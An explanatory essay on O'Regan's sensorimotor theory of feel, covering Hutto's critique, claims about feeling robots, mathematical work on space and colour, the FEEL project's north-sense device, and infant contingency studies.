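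### Does the brain have to know the laws?

The philosopher Daniel Hutto liked the emphasis on action but thought O'Regan and Noë had not gone far enough. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, argued that by writing of "mastery" or "knowledge" of laws, they reintroduced the internal rules and representations they wanted to do without. He quoted passages in which they described the brain as assuming, judging and concluding things.

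They could reply that they meant practical know-how, like the ability to tie a shoelace, but Hutto doubted that seeing is such a skill. People learn to tie shoelaces and can show others how, while seeing is more like breathing. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without mastering it, and eyes and brains might conform to sensorimotor laws in the same way. He proposed keeping the claim that these laws shape experience and dropping the claim that anyone, or any brain, knows them.

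In a 2014 paper, O'Regan responded to a later version of this challenge by Hutto and Myin, O'Regan's former co-author, who wanted to drop cognitive access as well. O'Regan was willing to describe access without mentioning representations, but not to give it up. Without some further requirement, the theory would imply that digestion, thermostats and missile guidance systems feel, since they all interact with their surroundings in lawful ways.

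That is a good reason to keep cognitive access. It does not answer Hutto's original complaint, which was about the lower level, where O'Regan still writes of the brain "exercising mastery" of softness. O'Regan comes closer to answering it in the reply to Block, where he says that brain mechanisms are tuned to the laws in the sense that they can sort them into categories and use those categories to guide behaviour. A mechanism can do this without knowing anything in the ordinary sense. Whether it can do so without representing anything depends on how one defines representation, and Hutto would probably ask why O'Regan still needs the word "mastery".

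### Machines that feel

If feel is a way of interacting with the world, non-living things could in principle have it too. O'Regan said this before the book appeared. *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, a Conscious Robots page about a talk he gave in 2010, says robots that can have a self and access their own interactions should be able to have phenomenal consciousness.

Verschure began his interview by asking whether the robot in one of the Terminator films would feel pain when it ends up in a burning vat. O'Regan said yes. Later Verschure described a robot he could build that would squeeze objects, register the pressure on its fingertips and classify the objects as hard or soft. O'Regan asked that a needle pricking the robot's finger also interrupt its other processing. He agreed that with this addition the robot would have feel, and said that where to draw the line between feeling and not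 feeling is "just a matter of choice".

This is a much lower standard than the one in the 2014 paper, where the dishwashing robot had to be aware of its wider situation. Saying that Verschure's robot has feels without being conscious of them would not reconcile the two, because in 2014 O'Regan rejected the idea of a basic kind of feel that requires no higher-order access. The later standard is more carefully argued, and a robot with a simple classifier would not meet it.

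O'Regan has made bold forecasts about artificial consciousness. In 2011 O'Regan told Duch and colleagues that robots need nothing special built into them to be conscious. O'Regan expected that once artificial agents can think about their own states, interact with their environments and have social lives, people will start calling them conscious, and the agents will say so too. O'Regan also predicted that artificial beings would "soon" surpass humans in intelligence, sensibility and creativity, and have higher moral standards. The 2014 paper attributes resistance to such ideas to an "anthropocentric fear" of losing the last thing that separates people from machines. That may be true of some critics, but it does not show that their arguments are wrong. O'Regan returned to the subject in *On the "feel" of things* (O'Regan and Erickson-Davis), an interview that also covers the ethics of AI.

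The Berlin talk that promised feeling machines "very soon" took place in 2025. It was part of a seminar that met on Fridays from 25 April that year, according to Science of Intelligence's *Mind, Body, Environment* (2025), and the date of the talk, 9 May, was a Friday. The abstract gives no date by which such machines should exist and no test for recognising one.

O'Regan's examples are robots with bodies, not language models. But his theory seems to imply that a model that only receives and produces text could not have the feel of red or of softness, however well it described them, because it has no body whose movements change what it senses. Giving it cameras and hands would remove that obstacle, and whether it had these feels would then depend on cognitive access.

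The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2026 that consciousness more likely depends on life than on computation. An argument in O'Regan's 2014 paper also applies to this view. Some people suspect that the brain systems behind drives, emotions or arousal produce feel. O'Regan replies that they would still have to explain what about the chemistry of those systems makes it feel like something, and one could ask the same about metabolism. The argument is strong against anyone who claims to have closed the explanatory gap, but weaker against someone who claims only that life is the better bet because every creature known to be conscious is alive. O'Regan does not hold that computation is sufficient either, since a feeling robot also needs a body and a world that can surprise it. The two views differ on whether a machine that interacted with the world exactly as a living creature does could still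 lack feel. O'Regan holds that it would have feel if it also had the right kind of access to those interactions.

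## What did the work with David Philipona and the FEEL project add?

O'Regan and Noë had described the laws that link movement to sensation only in words. David Philipona, who worked at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris and later in O'Regan's laboratory, expressed some of them mathematically. He and O'Regan first studied how a brain could discover that space has three dimensions, then why some colours seem purer than others. FEEL, a six-year European project led by O'Regan, later funded a larger programme that included both subjects.

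### Counting the dimensions of space

Philipona, O'Regan and the physicist Jean-Pierre Nadal suggested in *Is there something out there?* (2003) that brains form notions such as body, environment and space by trying to explain, with as few numbers as possible, how their inputs depend on their outputs. They supported this with a procedure that lets a simulated organism with arbitrary wiring work out the dimension of the space it is in.

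The procedure relies on compensable changes, which are changes in sensory input that the perceiver can cancel by moving. If an object moves a metre away, its image shrinks, and walking a metre forward restores the image. Walking cannot undo a change in the object's colour. An organism can therefore identify spatial changes without knowing what its sensors and muscles are.

*Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, the Neurorobotics Project's software version of the method, gives the count as *d* = *p* + *e* − *b*. Here *p* is the number of independent ways the input can vary when only the body moves, *e* is the number when only the environment changes, and *b* is the number when both do. *d* is the number of dimensions in which body movements and environmental changes can compensate for each other. Before counting, the organism sets aside signals about its own posture, which it can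 identify because they stay the same when it keeps still and the environment changes.

The simplest case is a sensor and a lamp that both slide along a line. The sensor has several light-sensitive cells, and their readings depend only on the distance between sensor and lamp. One number is therefore enough to describe how the readings vary, whether the sensor moves, the lamp moves, or both do. So *d* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the organism concludes that its space has one dimension. If the lamp instead stays put and changes only in brightness, *d* is different. Brightness and distance affect the pattern of readings differently, so describing both takes two numbers, and *d* = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The sensor needs several cells because a single cell could not distinguish a dimmer lamp from a more distant one.

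In a companion paper from the same year, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the idea to a virtual rat's head. It had two eyes with 80 light-sensitive cells in total, two sound sensors and eight whiskers. They scrambled these 90 signals into 300 inputs and controlled the head through 300 equally scrambled outputs. Nine lights made up the surroundings.

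The algorithm found 14 independent ways in which the body could change the input. Six were for the position and orientation of the head, three for the direction of each eye, and one for the amount of light entering each eye. The nine lights could each move in three dimensions, which added 27 ways for the environment to change the input. When the body and the lights both varied, the algorithm found 35 independent changes rather than 41. The overlap, 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, matches the three directions in which a rigid object can move and the three ways in which it can turn. The algorithm also found motor commands that moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

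This is a working example of the 2001 claim that a brain could learn about the world even if its nerves were scrambled. Scrambling changes the signals but not the fact that two situations produce the same signal, and the method uses only such matches. But the simulation made the task easier by keeping the surroundings still while the head moved and the head still while the lights moved, which a real newborn cannot arrange. Philipona and colleagues also admitted that their earlier method had needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy", and the improved one could not yet distinguish moving from turning. The lights also never changed in brightness. If the lights had all dimmed together, the rat could have compensated by opening its pupils, and the count would have included a non-spatial dimension.

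### Why some colours stand out

Colour is harder to fit into the theory than softness. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, treated the colour of a surface as a law about what the surface does to light. Tilting a red page, or carrying it from a window to a lamp, changes the light that falls on it, and the reflected light changes in a way characteristic of that page.

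The human eye has three types of colour receptor, so it registers any light as three numbers. If *u* stands for the three responses to the light falling on a surface, and *v* for the three responses to the light the surface reflects, then *v* = *Au* to a good approximation, where *A* is a table of nine numbers (a 3 × 3 matrix) specific to that surface. For a grey surface that reflects half the light at every wavelength, the matrix simply halves all three responses.

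If the receptor responses are combined suitably, the matrix reduces to roughly three multipliers. As an invented example, a dull brown surface might have multipliers of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a vivid red one 0.7, 0.03 and 0.02. The light from the red surface then varies almost entirely in one number instead of three, however the incoming light varies. A matrix is singular if it flattens at least one dimension completely, so that the input can't be recovered from the output. The red surface's matrix is nearly singular, as is that of a surface with two large multipliers and one close to zero.

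Philipona and O'Regan compared these surfaces with the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name a standard set of colour chips. They found a close match between the most nearly singular surfaces and the reds, yellows, greens and blues that have their own names in many languages. The approach also fitted data on unique hues, such as a red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. These matches were interesting because neither colour categories nor their best examples correspond to the known sensory mechanisms of colour vision, as Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) point out in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*.

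Two philosophers, Johnson and Wright, rejected the result in *Reply to Philipona and O’Regan*. They argued that the empirical meaning of the mathematics was unclear, that the index used to measure singularity was faulty, and that parts of the comparison with the survey lacked the necessary statistics. Philipona and O’Regan answered in *Reply to Johnson and Wright* that their critics had misunderstood the purpose of the paper and "some elementary mathematical concepts". A simplified measure of singularity later gave a similar fit to the colour data, so the complaint about the index does not seem to invalidate the result. The objection about meaning is harder to answer, because a match between surfaces and colour names doesn't show that brains use the singularities. The result may explain why people single out red rather than yellowish green, but it doesn't explain why seeing either colour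 feels like anything.

### What FEEL set out to do

The European Research Council awarded O'Regan an Advanced Grant, its grant for established scientists, for the FEEL project in its 2012 call. The project received about €2.37 million over six years. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, FEEL aimed to give the idea of a sensorimotor contingency a firm mathematical and conceptual basis, and to test the theory in colour vision, sensory substitution, child development and robotics. O'Regan expected the outcome to be "a fully-fledged theory of feel".

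The six-year project's final summary, CORDIS's *A new approach to understanding consciousness*, lists 9 postdoctoral researchers, more than 60 papers and 7 international workshops. It also lists two offshoots, a follow-up ERC project on sensory augmentation called FeelSpeech and a European robotics project called GoalRobots, with which FEEL was closely involved. Most of the work could have succeeded even if O'Regan were wrong about consciousness. The research on space and on infants examined how an organism learns sensorimotor laws, and the colour research concerned the quality of experiences. The clearest test of the theory of feel came from the devices that gave people a new sense, because the theory predicts that someone who masters a new set of laws should have a new kind of experience.

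### From counting dimensions to building space

Philipona's algorithm found how many dimensions space has. Alexander Terekhov, a roboticist in Paris, extended this mathematical work with O'Regan in *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (2013), showing how an agent could also acquire the notions of moving by a certain amount and being in a certain place.

Terekhov and O'Regan's simplest agent is a tray in which a muscle slides one light-sensitive cell from side to side. The agent receives the light reading and a body signal that depends on the muscle's length in some unknown way. It scans its surroundings and records which reading goes with which body signal. If everything outside shifts a little, the record no longer holds, but many of the old readings turn up again at different body signals. For example, the reading that went with body signal 3 might now go with body signal 5.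 Listing all such pairs of body signals gives a function, which they call φ.

For a given shift, φ is the same regardless of what the surroundings contain or where the shift began. It therefore describes a displacement separately from the thing displaced, which is much of what people mean by space.

They tested this on a simulated two-dimensional agent with nine light-sensitive cells and eight sensors for the position of its retina. The agent scanned a scene of 200 lights, jumped to a new position and scanned again. Repeating this for each point on a grid gave 8,281 different φ functions. The agent then saw a circle of lights move, followed by a second shape, which was another circle, a square, a triangle or a star. Comparing the φ functions let it judge whether the second shape had moved by the same amount. It could also tell its own jumps from a stretching of the scene, and could recognise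 that two routes led to the same place. The researchers chose the error thresholds themselves. They set the one for displacements so that the agent accepted 90% of very small differences as no difference, so that figure doesn't measure how well the agent performed.

The agent's body limits what it can learn. Because its retina could slide but not turn, the agent would treat position, but not orientation, as spatial. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), partly funded by FEEL, used a simulated robot arm with a retina at its tip. That agent learned a set of configurations structured as a plane combined with a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation.

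Terekhov and O'Regan also drew the much bolder conclusion that "there may in fact be no physical space". They described an agent in a world made only of sounds, which would form the same kind of notion about shifts in pitch. This shows that the right regularities are enough to produce something like a notion of space, even when nothing moves. It is not evidence that physical space does not exist. In the main simulations, the lights and the retina had positions in an ordinary plane, and those positions produced the regularities that the agent learned. According to the final summary, this line of work also led to applications in calibrating robot sensors and to advances in deep learning.

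### A sense of north

People have no known feeling of where north is. If O'Regan is right, they could gain one by wearing a device whose sound changes according to a fixed law as they turn relative to north, provided they master that law. Someone who only learns to interpret the sound, as hikers read a compass, would gain a skill without feeling where north is.

Frank Schumann and O'Regan first tried this in the laboratory. In *Sensory augmentation* (2017), they used headphones to play a sound that behaved as if it came from a distant source in the north. Participants, in groups of 23 and 15, sat in the dark on a motorised chair. During a short training period, the sound shifted by more or less than the person had turned. Afterwards people misjudged how far the chair had turned them, even with the sound off, so the signal had altered their sense of rotation. Schumann and O'Regan described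 the experience as truly perceptual.

The recalibration is good evidence that the sound affected perception, but not that anyone acquired a new feel, because it changed a sense of turning that the participants already had. The sound also imitated natural distant sounds, so the effect may have relied partly on abilities the participants had before the training.

The NaviEar, a device for use in everyday life, was a more demanding test. It consists of an orientation sensor worn on the head, a phone, and headphones that leave the ears open. When facing north, the wearer hears a bubbling sound at full volume in both ears. The sound fades out in the right ear as the wearer turns east and in the left ear as the wearer turns west, and both ears are silent when the wearer faces south.

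In *Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?* (2022), Christoph Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues describe training ten adults, including Witzel, as they walked around Paris. They planned at least eight sessions of 45 to 60 minutes over five days. They reasoned that a genuine feel must be automatic, like hearing where a sound comes from. Automatic use would not prove that someone had a feel of north, since reading is automatic too, but its absence would be evidence against it. They ran four tests in a park before and after the training.

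| Test | What automatic use should lead to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The signal points east or west instead of north | More disruption after training than before | Only response times in one of two tasks showed this |
| The signal is distorted along part of a walk | Reliable detection, at about 90% | Accuracy rose from 55% to 62%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Walking 18 steps straight ahead, blindfolded | The device helps more after training | It helped from the start, and training added nothing |
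| Walking a set path while ignoring a false signal | The false signal pulls people off course | No measurable effect |

People learned to use the NaviEar. They became faster at all the recorded training tasks and more accurate at most of them, and said that it took less effort than at first. Half reported aftereffects for some minutes after taking it off, such as still hearing the bubbles or immediately knowing the compass directions. But Witzel and colleagues concluded that using it had not become automatic enough to suggest a feel of north.

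With only ten people, the study could have missed a modest effect, and street noise made the training harder. The researchers replied to the first point that a real feel should have produced effects strong enough to detect in a small sample. The study failed to confirm the theory's prediction, but it does not refute the theory, because O'Regan can say that five days were too few to master the new law. To make the prediction easier to test, supporters would have to say in advance how much training should be enough.

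### Babies and their arms

Infants have to learn which parts of the world are their own bodies. FEEL studied how babies between 3 and 9 months old use sensorimotor laws to do this. In one study, *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, babies of 4, 6 and 8 months could control sounds and pictures on a screen by moving one arm. The researchers expected older babies to be better at moving just that arm. A control group saw and heard an equally striking display that did not depend on what they did.

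O'Regan's group found the effect surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with the usual mobile above the cot. In *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (2021), Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues therefore replaced the mobile with stimulation on the babies' wrists. Each time activity in the connected arm passed a threshold, the stimulation came on for half a second. Over five minutes, 20 six-month-olds moved the connected arm more than the other, and the difference appeared within the first minute. They also moved more than control babies who received the same pattern of stimulation regardless of their movements, so the stimulation alone cannot explain the result.

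The finding shows that six-month-olds can learn which arm has an effect, but it does not show what, if anything, the effect feels like to them.

After FEEL, O'Regan continued this work with researchers in Hamburg and Prague, using other funding. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, April 2025) simulates a baby with four limbs, one of them connected to a mobile. A small neural network sends out 600 muscle commands, many of which affect no limb and some of which affect several, and random noise disturbs each movement. The network therefore has to learn how to move one limb, as well as which limb moves the mobile.

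At each step the network also predicts what the mobile will do. The program divides each limb's possible activity into ten ranges and gives each range an interest score between 0 and 1. The score for that range jumps to 1 if the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, and falls by 0.1 if the prediction is right. The network then adjusts itself towards the range with the highest score, while also improving its predictions and staying near a normal level of activity. It receives no reward for moving the mobile.

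In 20 simulated sessions for each version of the task, the connected limb became more active than the others. The simulated babies also moved more when they controlled the mobile than when it moved independently of them, though the gap was smaller than in real infants. They took more than a minute to favour the connected limb, longer than real babies, and varied much less from one another. When Spisak and colleagues removed prediction, exploration, noise or realistic muscle control, the model no longer reproduced infant behaviour correctly.

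Those removals show what this particular model needs, which may not be what babies need. The researchers also chose the network's learning rate to best match the infant data, so its speed of learning is not an independent prediction. A simpler simulated baby by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues makes no predictions and just repeats movements that had an effect, yet it also comes to favour the connected limb.

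Disconnecting the mobile is a better way to choose between the two models. A baby who expects it to move might briefly try harder, and the 2025 model sometimes shows such a burst of movement, which the simpler model doesn't seem able to explain. But experimenters see the burst in only some studies of infants. The abstract of *Infants and Mobiles*, published in July 2026, still describes a dispute over whether babies in these experiments understand that they are causing the movement or simply repeat whatever makes the mobile move.
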